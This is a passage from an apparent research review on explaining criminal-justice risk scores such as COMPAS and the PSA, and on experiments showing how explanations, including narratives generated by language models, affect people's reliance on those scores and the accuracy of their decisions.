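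Explanations of complex models tend to cover only small regions, because a simple rule matches the model only close to the person whose score it explains. In one artificial example with d inputs, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg showed that a straight-line rule for certain people must either be wrong about at least a sixth of its region or cover no more than 3^(1−d) of the population. With ten inputs, that share is about one person in 20,000.

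Criminal records are structured differently from that example, and this is probably one of the easier fields for such an audit. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that some explanations of small tables of data can be checked. Their proof that auditing needs many cases also assumes that at least one input varies continuously, so it doesn't cover a tool whose inputs are all yes-or-no answers and counts. Their framework leaves out SHAP, because a list of Shapley values doesn't specify a region or a rule to test.

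Even a successful audit of this kind would not give a legislature the information it needs. In the two-group example, the rule "three or more arrests means high" applies to 35% of all defendants and "fewer means not high" to the other 65%. An auditor could test both rules with a few dozen reports and find no errors in the explanations, but would still not know the 36% and 12.5% figures. To calculate those, the auditor needs everyone's rating, group and later arrests, and the explanations don't help.

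Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, came to a similar conclusion by asking who produces the explanation. In a cooperative context, such as when a developer looks for faults in her own model, the person explaining and the person reading want the same thing. In an adversarial context, which for Bordt and colleagues includes bail and sentencing decisions, their interests conflict. The provider of the explanation knows that the reader may use it to attack the system, and so has a reason to make the system look unassailable.

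A provider can change an attribution and still give a correct one by choosing a different reference person. Bordt and colleagues argue that this ambiguity lets a provider pick whichever explanation suits it without the reader being able to detect the choice. An outside examiner can usually check only whether an explanation is consistent with the decision, and an examiner with enough access to do more would learn more by testing the decisions directly. Bordt and colleagues conclude that if society isn't willing to give the operator of a black box this much discretion, it has to forbid the black box and require an interpretable model.

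A criminal court doesn't fit their description perfectly. They treat a system's developer and its user as one party, because a bank and the firm that builds its software usually want the same thing. A judge has no comparable stake in defending COMPAS and may want to hear about its flaws as much as the defendant does. But an explanation from the company reflects the company's interests whoever reads it. The argument applies much less to the PSA, because its points table leaves no choice about how to explain a total of five.

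### What an audit of the whole system misses

Courts should still explain individual scores even if they publish good audits, since a tool can do well in an audit and be badly wrong about one man because of a typing mistake.

Suppose a man in group B has two prior arrests, and a clerk adds a third that belongs to someone with the same name. The tool now rates him high risk. Of the people with that rating, 60% are rearrested, compared with 30% of those with the rating he should have received. If he is not rearrested, the error lowers the share of high-rated people in group B who were rearrested from 60% to 59.7% in the audit, and raises the group's false positive rate from 12.5% to 12.7%. Nobody would notice, and studying the figures more closely wouldn't help, because the auditor's data contain the same false arrest. Only someone who knows the man's history and can see what the clerk entered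 will find the mistake, as a New York prisoner did when he found a wrong answer in his COMPAS assessment.

Wachter and colleagues based their case for counterfactual explanations on how useful they are to people affected by a decision. They say an explanation should help people understand the decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what would have to change for a better result in future. They also stress that a company can provide counterfactuals without publishing its model, so people need not wait for the argument over trade secrets to be settled.

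The man with the false arrest needs to be able to contest his score. From the explanation "You would not have been rated high with two arrests," he can learn both that the entry is wrong and that it caused his high rating.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues more generally in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent their own interests to the institutions that make decisions about them. Someone who knows the rules in advance can plan around them, and someone who learns afterwards how an institution applied them can point out a mistake or hold the decision-maker to account. A regulator can't fully substitute for self-advocacy because it may act on behalf of people in general, and years after a defendant's hearing.

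But her argument supports giving defendants more than a list of influential inputs. A defendant who wants to argue that a rule is unjust has to know the rule and the reasons for it, so self-advocacy also requires some of what Selbst and Barocas ask developers to document. If he suspects that the tool is harder on his group, he also needs its error rates. His lawyer can cite those rates but couldn't calculate them from his file.

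Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) are more sceptical of explanations that single out a few inputs. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, they argue that such explanations are useful only under conditions people tend to overlook. One is that the person can make the suggested change, but a defendant can't act on "one fewer arrest". Another is that the change affects nothing else in the person's life. A defendant who moves to a district with a better record may lose his job or move away from the relatives who would have driven him to court. The model also has to stay the same, so advice based on this year's cut-offs is no longer useful if the county redraws its release matrix.

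They also object to the power that such explanations give to whoever selects them. A score usually has many true counterfactuals, and someone must choose which few to show the defendant. Choosing the most helpful ones would require knowing a lot about his circumstances, which he may not want to share with the court that is deciding whether to jail him.

Most of this criticism concerns explanations used as advice, so it matters less to a defendant who only wants to check his record. But selection is a problem for him too. If a report shows only the two most influential inputs and the clerk's mistake is in the third, he will read a true explanation of his score and miss the error. A list of every answer used in the calculation would be better for checking his record.

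## How lay people use explained risk scores

Whether an explanation is true and whether it helps its reader are separate questions. To study whether explanations help, researchers have mostly recruited people online to read short descriptions of real defendants and estimate how likely each one is to be rearrested. They can randomly assign hundreds of these participants to different versions of the same report, which would be hard to do in a courthouse.

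### Measuring reliance on a score

To find out how far a score moves people, an experimenter has to know what they would have thought without it. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, showed the same defendants to two groups, only one of which saw the score, and compared the groups' average estimates. They call the result influence:

influence = (estimate with the score − estimate without it) / (score − estimate without it)

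Suppose people who know only the invented defendant's record put his risk at 50% on average, and people who also see his score of 80 put it at 65%. They have moved 15 points out of a possible 30, so the influence is 0.5. It would be 0 if they had ignored the score and 1 if they had adopted it. The formula is unreliable when the score and the unaided estimate are close, because it then divides by a number near zero. Green and Chen therefore left out defendants for whom the two differed by less than five percentage points.

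How far a score moves readers' estimates doesn't show whether they were wise to follow it. If the defendant's birth date is recorded wrongly and his correct score is 40, the same move from 50% to 65% takes readers further from the truth. When a score is right, someone who copies it blindly may well give the same answer as someone who thinks hard about the case, so over-reliance can be seen only when the score is wrong.

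It is hard to say when a risk score is wrong. Experimenters usually count a high score as wrong if police did not rearrest the person. But if a 60% score is accurate, police will not rearrest about 40 of every 100 people who receive it, so even an ideal reader would often seem to over-rely on the score. Experimenters can still use this measure to compare two versions of a report on similar defendants, because the problem affects both versions equally.

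Experimenters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a rearrest and 0 otherwise. An estimate of 65% scores 0.12 if there is a rearrest and 0.42 if there isn't. Green and Chen subtract the result from 1, so that higher is better. Someone who answers 50% for every defendant gets 0.75 on this scale, whatever the outcomes.

In a 2018 experiment, 554 people each assessed 25 defendants, with a bonus for accuracy. People who didn't see the tool's risk score had an average accuracy score of 0.756, compared with 0.786 for those who did and 0.807 for the tool alone. In the data behind the experiment, about 30% of released defendants missed court or were rearrested. If the same was true of the defendants in the experiment, a person who put every defendant's risk at 30% would have averaged 0.79, about the same as participants who saw the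 tool's risk score.

More confident people also tended to be less accurate. Of the 156 who described how they had used the score, ten had simply followed it, and this group did best.

### Explained scores against unexplained ones

Green and Chen didn't explain their scores. Ibrahim and colleagues took over their measures and added explanations, using the Florida model described earlier. After dropping people who failed attention checks or gave poor answers, they had 559 participants, each of whom assessed 30 defendants on a scale from 0 to 10. Everyone saw the defendant's profile, including race and gender, which the model did not use. What else they saw depended on which of six conditions they were in:

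| Shown with the profile | Average accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 0.71 | 0 |
| The score alone | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Score and full lists of inputs that raised or lowered it | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Score and only the top input from each list | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Score and three varied counterfactuals | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Score and three counterfactuals limited to age, prior convictions and degree of charge | 0.74 | 0.38 |

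The "gap" is the distance between people with no score and the model itself, which averaged 0.80. In symbols, the share closed is (S − B) / (R − B), where S is the average accuracy in a condition, B the accuracy of people with no score, and R the model's. (The figure of 0.71 for B follows from the others.)

Every group that saw a score did better than the group that didn't, but none did as well as the model. Adding an explanation brought no significant improvement over the score alone. The groups given explanations did slightly worse, but the difference was at most 0.02, which is too small to conclude that explanations do harm.

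The unaided participants are a weak baseline because, at about 0.71, they did worse than someone who picks 5 for every defendant. The score may therefore have helped them partly by pulling them away from extreme guesses, which doesn't require them to understand the model.

Participants didn't seem to notice that the explanations weren't helping. On average, they rated the explanations as moderately useful or slightly better, except for the limited counterfactuals, which they rated lower. Participants who found the explanations more useful were no more accurate than those who found them less useful. A court that tested a new report by asking judges whether they liked it could easily reach the wrong conclusion about whether it helped them.

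### Cases where the score was wrong

When the model was wrong about a defendant, rating high someone who did not reoffend or low someone who did, people who saw the varied counterfactuals did significantly better than people who saw the score alone. The other three kinds of explanation made no significant difference. These results bear most directly on over-reliance, and they give no good evidence for the usual fear that explanations make people follow wrong scores more readily.

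The counterfactuals may have helped by giving people a way to spot weak scores. One participant said they usually lowered their own estimate if a defendant was close to the age at which the score would have been lower. This is a sensible use of a counterfactual, since a score that would drop after a birthday a few months away deserves less weight.

Another possibility is that reading three counterfactuals, each describing someone similar who gets the opposite result, might make people doubt any score, right or wrong. That would help when the score was wrong and hurt when it was right. The overall figures fit this explanation. If people who saw varied counterfactuals did better on the wrong scores but no better overall, they probably did slightly worse on the right ones. A judge who became generally more sceptical would avoid some of the tool's mistakes but also ignore some of its good advice.

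It is also uncertain whether the effect is real. Ibrahim and colleagues compared four kinds of explanation on many outcomes and counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. With that many comparisons, we should expect one or two results to be significant by chance. The finding needs a replication that focuses on wrong scores from the start.

Only the people who saw the varied counterfactuals gave ratings of the model's accuracy that matched how accurate it had been on their own 30 defendants. For fairness, measured by the model's false positive rates for black and white defendants, only the ratings from people who saw the full lists of inputs matched. But people in every group, including the one without explanations, gave the score more weight when the model was more accurate on their cases.

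Some participants complained that the counterfactuals were irrelevant because they described how the result could have been different rather than explaining the actual result. Others stopped using them because the examples were too different from the defendant, with implausible numbers of convictions or very different ages. The software had generated the examples at random, so a program that searched for the ones most similar to the defendant might work better.

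### Race

A score's influence might also depend on the defendant's race. Green and Chen found that when the score was higher than the unaided estimate, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white ones, so people were more willing to raise their estimate of a black defendant's risk. When the score was lower, its influence was almost the same for both (0.61 and 0.60).

When the score was higher, it raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for black defendants and by 6.3 for white defendants, a small difference. But the tool did not use race, so the people using it introduced that difference, and an audit of the tool alone would not detect it.

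Participants also went above the tool's score more often for black defendants (30% of the time) than for white ones (22%). Race itself made no significant difference once Green and Chen controlled for the rest of the defendant's profile. Participants tended to go higher for defendants with more prior arrests and convictions, or a past missed court date, and black defendants had more of these on average. The score already included those facts, so participants were in effect counting them twice. An explanation listing what had gone into the score might prevent this mistake, but Green and Chen did not test one.

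Ibrahim and colleagues found the opposite pattern. In every group that saw a score, people's estimates were lower relative to the model's for black defendants than for white ones. The difference ranged from 0.15 points on the ten-point scale for the unexplained score to 0.59 for the varied counterfactuals.

The contradiction comes partly from measurement. How far people end up from a score depends on how high the score was. Suppose the model gives one man an 8 and another a 4, and readers who would have given both a 5 move halfway towards the score. They end up 1.5 points below the model for the first man and 0.5 above it for the second, although they treated both scores the same way. If the model gave black defendants higher scores on average, some of the racial difference in these gaps would appear even if no one thought about race. Influence corrects for the starting point, and Ibrahim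 and colleagues found no significant racial difference in it.

The same reasoning may explain why the difference was largest with varied counterfactuals. Defendants with high scores were paired with examples in which they would have been low risk, and all others with examples in which they would have been high risk. If black defendants had high scores more often, their counterfactuals would more often have led readers to lower their estimates of risk.

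But some participants did think about race. One wrote that they had assumed the algorithm would reflect racism and tended to lower its scores for black defendants. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that publicity about biased algorithms had made people wary. In Green and Chen's experiment, nobody who described their strategy mentioned correcting for biased arrests.

The experiments also paid participants differently. Under Green and Chen's bonus, participants who adjusted a score for fairness could lose money if the adjustment made their estimate less accurate, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues describe only a fixed fee of $2.40. The defendants and the models differed as well. Neither experiment varied these things one at a time, so it isn't possible to say which mattered.

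A third experiment, reported by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, used Pennsylvania records and 531 online participants and found no racial difference in how people used the scores. But the researchers had decided in advance to accept a result only if chance would produce it less than 0.1% of the time. For Green and Chen's difference in influence, that figure was 2%, so it would also have failed this test. A modest racial difference in how people use scores is still possible, but the evidence for it is not strong.

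### Seeing the score first

Psychologists have found that when people see a number before making an estimate, their estimate often stays too close to that number, an effect called anchoring. Since judges usually get the score along with the file, an obvious remedy would be to make them write down their own estimate before they see the score.

Fogliato and colleagues tested whether anchoring affected how people used the tool. After some practice cases, each participant assessed 25 people with the tool's help. Half the participants saw the tool's estimate immediately. The others gave their own estimate first, then saw the tool's and could revise. If anchoring mattered, the first group's estimates should have been closer to the tool's.

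People ended up closer to the tool's estimate when they made their own prediction before seeing it. On average, their predictions started 18.8 percentage points away from the estimate and ended 13.3 points away, while people who saw the estimate immediately ended 16.1 points away. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people who had already given their own answer felt free to accept advice, while those who saw the estimate immediately may have wanted to show that they weren't just copying it. Accuracy was practically the same in both groups, at about 57% for yes-or-no predictions, compared with 66% for the tool.

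Fogliato and colleagues note that in a second experiment by Green and Chen, people who recorded an estimate first were more accurate. Recording an estimate first may therefore improve accuracy or leave it unchanged, but in Pennsylvania it made people rely on the tool more, which a court worried about anchoring would not want.

The experiment also showed that people's measured reliance on the tool depends on the kind of answer they are asked for. People who revised their percentage estimates moved them, on average, 37% of the way to the tool's estimate. Green and Chen's figure was 61%, but they compared group averages, while Fogliato and colleagues compared each person's estimates before and after seeing the tool's. When the same people instead answered yes or no to whether the defendant had been rearrested, they changed only about 10% of their answers, and their agreement with the tool rose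 from 62% to 65%.

People don't turn percentages into predictions consistently. In about a quarter of the cases where participants put the risk below 50%, they still predicted a rearrest. Overall, they predicted a rearrest for 59% of the people they assessed, but only 42% were rearrested. A score could therefore considerably change a judge's estimate of the risk without changing the decision to release or detain. However, participants saw only the tool's percentage, and a printed recommendation might have changed more of their answers.

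### Trust in a biased model

Following a risk score is different from saying you trust the model behind it. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) studied trust among 47 law students, who knew more about the subject than the average online worker. All of them said they had at least some familiarity with how courts make bail decisions. The students overwhelmingly said a bail model should leave out race and gender, and they most wanted it to use earlier jail terms and missed court dates.

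Lakkaraju and Bastani's model instead used race and gender and ignored the other two. They showed 41 of the students either the model's actual rules or one of three simplified explanations of it, and asked whether the students would trust the model enough to deploy it. The explanations described the whole model rather than one person's score.

| What the students saw | Share who would trust the model |
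|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 10% |
| An explanation with none of the four | 70% |
| An explanation with jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 88% |

All three explanations matched the model's predictions for at least 97% of defendants, so fidelity can't account for the differences. The students' comments also suggest that they decided mainly by looking for race and gender. The experimenters had warned them that the explanations showed only correlations, but the students were still misled.

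With about ten students in each group, the exact percentages mean little, and 9.1% is probably a single person. But a jump from one in ten to seven in ten or more is too large to explain by chance. Six other students could ask for different explanations of the same model, including how it treated people of different races and genders, and only one trusted it. That group is far too small to prove that asking questions is a remedy, but the idea is worth testing.

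The students were in the position of a county choosing a tool rather than a judge assessing a defendant. They never used the model on a case, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have followed its wrong scores. It does show that legally trained readers can find an explanation convincing because of what it leaves out. The students had no way of knowing anything was missing. Their rule of thumb was reasonable, but it only works if the list of inputs is complete.

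### Professionals and online workers

In Catalonia, researchers gave similar tasks to 541 online workers and 68 people with relevant training, including staff who use RisCanvi at work. The participants judged 11 cases adapted from real prison records. Most of them then saw the estimates from a statistical version of RisCanvi, without an explanation, and could revise their own.

The measure was the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Guessing gives 0.5. The trained participants averaged 0.64 before they saw the tool's estimate and 0.71 afterwards. In one round with online workers, the figure rose from 0.58 to 0.67 when the tool gave its estimate as a probability, but only from 0.61 to 0.62 when it gave a position relative to other prisoners. The difference between the two formats was not statistically significant.

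The tool may account for only part of the improvement. A small group of online workers who never saw its estimate scored 0.65, higher than the others' first attempts. People who knew that help was coming may have put less effort into their first answer, in which case a before-and-after comparison would overstate how much the tool helped.

People who knew more did not always rely on the tool less. Participants with a background in criminology or the prison system revised 37% of their estimates, online workers about 26%, and data scientists only 13%. These figures are rough because there were few cases and few trained participants, but they are a reason not to assume that experts ignore scores or that lay people accept them without question.

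In group discussions afterwards, some of the professionals said that when they fill in the form for a prisoner, they sometimes offset a high answer to one question with a lower answer to another so that the final score fits their own opinion. Experiments with ready-made scores can't capture this practice. Anyone who takes such a score as an independent check on that opinion will be mistaken, and an explanation based on the recorded answers won't reveal the adjustment.

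### What online participants can show about judges

Online experiments are useful for comparing versions of a report. If a format confuses hundreds of educated adults with no distractions, a court should hesitate to give it to a busy judge. The experiments are much less useful for predicting how strongly judges will follow a score, because the participants have no reputation to protect and nobody goes to jail because of their answers.

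They also work fast. Fogliato and colleagues found that half of all assessments took ten seconds or less, even though about 900 of the 1,438 people who started had already failed an attention check and been excluded. People who spend ten seconds on a case hardly have time to read an explanation, let alone compare it with the file. When an explanation makes no difference online, the reason may be that few people read it properly. (In Pennsylvania, at least, the main results held up without the quickest answers.)

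Participants in these experiments also had less information than a judge might have. They saw little beyond what the tool had used, apart from race and gender in some cases, so they had few good reasons to depart from its score. A judge who knows more than the tool could be right or wrong to depart from the score, and an online experiment can't show how often each would happen.

Fogliato and colleagues expect that judges might well give similar answers to the lay participants if they did the same task, but they mainly doubt that those answers would tell us much about sentences. Among people convicted of drug offences in their data, judges incarcerated 68% of those charged with felonies and 21% of those charged with misdemeanours, although the two groups had similar rearrest rates (47% and 45%). The judges evidently responded to the seriousness of the crime, which had little effect on the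 participants' predictions. A score could therefore change a judge's view of the risk without changing the sentence, if the sentence depends mostly on the offence.

This objection is weaker for bail, where the decision depends much more on a forecast. A change in the judge's estimate can therefore affect the outcome more directly, though the seriousness of the charge can still matter.

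## What plain-language narratives do to reliance

Ibrahim and colleagues tested explanations that were lists of inputs and short "what if" statements, but many readers would rather have a paragraph. A narrative explanation is written in ordinary prose and produced by a person, a template or a language model. Language models have made it practical to attach one to every score. Fluent prose is easy to understand but also easy to believe, so it could make people follow a score more often whether or not the score is right.

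### From a score to a sentence

Writing a narrative usually takes three steps, and each one leaves something out. Take the invented defendant, who is under 23, has three or more prior arrests and has missed a court date.

1. The writer replaces the probability with a label. His 80% becomes "high risk". A defendant with 70% gets the same label, and the reader no longer sees that police did not rearrest about 20 of every 100 people like him.
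2. The writer cuts the list of attributions down to the main reasons. SHAP gave 25 points to his age, 25 to his prior arrests and 10 to the missed court date. A writer who keeps the top two drops the missed court date, and usually also the reference person, without whom "25 points" has no clear meaning.
3. The writer turns the reasons into prose: "The defendant is at high risk of rearrest, mainly because of his age and his record."

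That sentence is accurate, but it leaves out that removing either his age or his record alone would lower his score to 40, well below the cut-off of 50. Most readers would probably take the two as separate marks against him and assume that he would still be fairly risky without one of them. "His record" is also vague, since it could mean arrests, convictions or the missed hearing. And "because" could mean that the tool adds points for youth, which is true, or that youth makes him offend, which SHAP can't show.

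Very different models can produce the same attributions, so a writer who has only the attributions can't fix the main problem by writing more carefully. To write that the defendant would not be high risk at 23, someone has to run the model again with his age set to 23.

### Labels, percentages and frequencies

Courts were replacing numbers with labels long before language models. But a label's meaning changes with the place and the tool. A writer could reasonably call anyone with the top PSA score for new arrests "highest risk", although police rearrested people with that score much more often in Montana than in Boone County.

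A careless writer, human or machine, could also easily turn a COMPAS score of "8 out of 10" into "an 80% chance" of rearrest, although the score is a rank. In New York's probation data, police rearrested only about half of the people rated high risk.

A percentage avoids this confusion but can still sound like a fact about one defendant. Stating the same number as a frequency makes the group and both outcomes explicit: "Of every 100 people with these answers, police rearrested about 80 and did not rearrest about 20." This is much longer than "80% risk", so it is an obvious thing to cut from a summary.

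Some evidence supports keeping a number. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, in which people made better decisions when they saw a prediction with its uncertainty than when they saw the prediction alone. (LLM stands for large language model.) In Catalonia, online workers seemed to gain more from a probability than from a rank, but the difference could have been chance. Neither result shows how judges read the formats. A judge who has seen hundreds of PSA reports may have a good sense of what a 6 means locally, and no online participant has that experience.

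### How software writes the text

Marusich and colleagues describe two systems that turn the output of explanation software into prose. XAIStories, by Martens and colleagues (2025), uses a language model to write a story from the SHAP values or counterfactuals for one prediction. General users found the stories more convincing than raw SHAP output in 93% of cases, and more convincing than raw counterfactuals in 90%.

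Explingo, by Zytek and colleagues (2024), uses two language models. The "narrator" writes a text from the SHAP output, and the "grader" rates it for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. The narratives did especially well on accuracy and completeness. Some were too long, which is hard to avoid when a complete text has to cover a model with 25 inputs.

A grader of this kind helps catch serious errors, such as a language model inventing a reason or reversing the direction of an effect. It can do little about the hypothetical defendant's problem. If it compares the sentence about age and record with the SHAP list, it will find both reasons at the top, and it might at most flag that the sentence leaves out the missed court date. The joint effect of age and arrests isn't on the list, so a text that omits it still matches.

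Other systems use no separate explanation software; a language model makes the prediction and then writes reasons for it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, stress that such a text is an argument that the answer is correct and need not describe how the model reached it. They watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and nine took its responses to be at least somewhat faithful accounts of how it had reached an answer. The people who firmly rejected this idea all knew a lot about language models.

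Most of the experiments on narratives use this second kind of text. Their findings about how prose affects people's decisions probably apply whatever the prose describes, but they can't show how often a narrative about a court's risk tool would be accurate.

### Readers feel that they understand more

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested whether a narrative helps people read the charts that explanation software produces. They showed 128 online participants seven charts, including a SHAP chart of one patient's risk of death and a LIME chart for heart attacks. Each participant saw every chart twice, once alone and once with a text about it written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. After each viewing, they rated two statements from 1 to 5, one about understanding how the predictive model works and one about trusting its prediction.

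With the text, average understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 and average trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Understanding rose for all seven charts. People who rarely used explanation tools gained the most, a group that presumably includes most judges. The gains were similar in a smaller trial with an older model, GPT-4o, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on the latest model.

These are ratings of how people felt. Truss and colleagues didn't check whether participants could predict what the model would do, or whether the predictions they trusted more were correct. Nearly all of the increase in trust went along with the increase in perceived understanding. Someone who reads the sentence about age and record might also feel they understand the score, yet get the obvious follow-up question wrong.

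Truss and colleagues also instructed the language model to end each explanation with how the chart helps real users, and to include any accuracy improvements the original study had reported. The text about faulty circuit boards therefore ended with the statement that such charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That is a good reason to trust a system, but people who saw only the chart weren't given it. This chart was among those with the largest gains in both ratings. A vendor writing the narratives for its own risk tool would have a strong incentive to include such a sentence.

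The text had six parts, but participants spent only about 5% longer on pages that included it, a difference that could be due to chance. The text may have saved them time working out the chart, or many of them may have skimmed it.

The evidence on XAIStories is better in one respect, because Martens and colleagues tested understanding objectively. According to Marusich and colleagues, people who read the stories tended to understand the model's reasoning much better than people who saw the raw SHAP output, but they were no more or less likely to agree with the model's decisions.

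### More agreement without more accuracy

Marusich and colleagues measured the decisions of 320 online participants, who each looked at 20 people described in a table and predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. One group saw only that prediction. The other three also saw a narrative from the model explaining the prediction in a neutral, a persuasive or an extremely persuasive style. To discourage skimming, the text appeared word by word, and the answer buttons appeared only when it was complete.

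No style of narrative made a significant difference to accuracy. However, people who read the neutral narrative followed the prediction significantly more often than people who saw the prediction alone. The ordinary persuasive style had a similar but less certain effect, and the extreme style had a weaker one, possibly because people found it unconvincing. A court would therefore not prevent this effect by forbidding vendors to use persuasive language, since the neutral narrative produced it most clearly.

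It may seem odd that people could follow a fairly good model more often and be no more accurate. An invented example with 100 predictions, 70 right and 30 wrong, shows how it can happen:

| | Follows right predictions | Follows wrong predictions | Total followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 56 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 71 | 56 + 15 = 71 |
| With a narrative | 59 of 70 | 18 of 30 | 77 | 59 + 12 = 71 |

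In a yes-or-no task, rejecting a wrong prediction gives the right answer. The reader in the example gains three correct decisions by following more right predictions and loses three by following more wrong ones.

Something like this seems to have happened in the experiment. People who saw the prediction alone were fairly good at following it when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. People given narratives followed wrong predictions more often, which accounted for much of the overall increase. The share of people who did better than the model was 30% with the prediction alone and 31% with the neutral narrative, compared with 23% and 24% with the two persuasive ones.

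The team had not planned these last two analyses in advance, and the difference in who beat the model was not statistically significant. The main result, that reliance rose but accuracy did not, came from planned tests with random assignment. Participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, which should have helped them notice when the model was unreliable. Judges seldom get such feedback, so the effect on them could be larger.

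### When explanations help more than they hurt

Kim and colleagues found a similar effect with factual questions, but their figures show that more reliance isn't always a bad bargain. They asked 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each person saw answers from an imaginary language model called Theta, half of them right and half wrong. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The table shows how often people gave the correct final answer, with a simple average of the two columns added:

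| Shown with Theta's answer | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

An explanation made people more likely to accept Theta's answers, by 11 points when the answer was right and about 5 when it was wrong, so people were slightly more accurate overall with the explanation. The comparison slightly favors explanations, because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Participants already accepted 78% of the wrong answers without any explanation, which left little room for an increase.

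The balance also depends on how accurate the model is. If Theta had been right 80% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have been correct 58% of the time with the bare answer, 66% with an explanation, 65% with sources and 69% with both. When a model is very accurate, anything that increases agreement with it helps people answer correctly more often. Risk tools are not that accurate. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time in Broward County, and a judge who follows it when it is wrong may jail someone who would have come back to court without trouble.

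Explanations can also discourage follow-up questions, a less visible effect that may matter more in a courtroom. Kim and colleagues found that when Theta gave a wrong answer with nothing else, 65% of participants wanted to ask it a follow-up question, compared with 28% when the wrong answer came with an explanation. Participants who saw the explanation were also more confident in their own final answers, although these were wrong more often. A bail hearing relies on somebody asking why a score is high, and a satisfying explanation could stop people from wanting to ask.

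### Evaluators with something at stake

Answering trivia online is very different from deciding a case. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with people doing a real job. For MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 entries in a health competition should go on to the next round. They worked without help, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with the recommendation and a written rationale.

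Evaluators who saw GPT-4's recommendations were 19% more likely to make the decision it recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Both groups that saw recommendations did better than the group that didn't. Adding a rationale increased compliance but did not improve the quality of decisions compared with the recommendation alone. Persuasive rationales and those that were consistent across criteria had the most influence. Lane and colleagues conclude that evaluators treated a coherent story as a sign that the recommendation was sound.

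*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, the team's earlier account by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports that the rationale made no significant difference on objective criteria, which evaluators could check against the application. On subjective criteria, which depended on personal judgment, evaluators followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale. The effect was the same for the 72 experts and the 156 volunteers from the wider community.

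If judges behave similarly, a narrative would have little influence on whether they think the defendant missed a hearing last year, because the file contains the answer. It would have more influence on whether they think he is likely to respond well to supervision, which nobody can look up. But a risk score differs from both because it is a statistical estimate that later events can partly test, and the evaluators had nothing like it.

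More recent reports are less favourable to narratives. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an August 2026 article from a technology services firm, reports that recommendations alone brought evaluators closer to four experts' verdicts, but recommendations with rationales did not. The rationales led evaluators to reject substantially more entries that the experts would have passed. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* gives a similar account. Both articles are second-hand reports of one experiment. They conflict with the 2025 version on whether evaluators with rationales did better than those without help, so they deserve less weight than the team's own papers.

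The emphasis on rejections is still relevant to bail. Nobody sees whether a rejected project would have succeeded or whether a detained defendant would have returned to court, so the decision-maker can't learn from a mistaken rejection or detention. This makes a persuasive argument for rejection more dangerous than an equally persuasive argument for acceptance, where later events may reveal the mistake.

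The evaluators were experienced and their decisions had consequences, so this experiment is the best evidence that the effect isn't confined to inattentive online workers. But nobody argued the other side to them, whereas a judge hears a defence lawyer who may attack the score. The experiment also measured quality by other people's opinions, because nobody could know which projects would eventually succeed.

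### A study with language models as readers

Lukassen and colleagues, whose SHAP values described forecasts of household electricity use, went further in separating different kinds of usefulness. They ran five experiments, four of which asked whether a reader of a narrative could:

- predict the model's output;
- predict how the output would change if an input changed;
- still understand the model on a new case that came without a narrative;
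- recognise unusual cases in which the model was unreliable.

In the other experiment, the reader got text without useful content, to test whether any benefit came from the narrative's content or just from the extra text. The team concluded that the narratives prompted trust rather than helping readers decide.

But the readers were language models standing in for people. A language model processes every word and doesn't get tired or worry about its reputation, so it may not be persuaded by the same texts as a judge. The conclusion is weak evidence about human readers, and the study's electricity forecasts have little in common with criminal records.

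The tests are worth repeating with lawyers. The sentence about the invented defendant fails the second test, because someone who reads "mainly because of his age and his record" may feel that they understand his score but can't say what it would be at 23. The test with empty text would also show whether a court's narratives carry information or merely make a report look more thorough.

### Making a wrong score easier to notice

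Narratives have improved decisions in some settings. Truss and colleagues cite work in radiology in which diagnoses were more accurate with written explanations from language models than without any language model support. A radiologist can check the scan for the shadow the text describes. A judge can check some reasons against the file in the same way, such as the number of prior arrests, but can't tell from the file whether the tool has given those arrests the right weight.

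The comparison closest to a court is *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an online study of parole decisions. The researchers concluded that explanations about fairness reduced bias in decisions people made with a machine's help. They simulated the recommendations and explanations, partly because they couldn't run explanation software on COMPAS and partly to control how biased each recommendation was. They acknowledge that this limits what the results imply about real systems, particularly how persuasive those systems would be.

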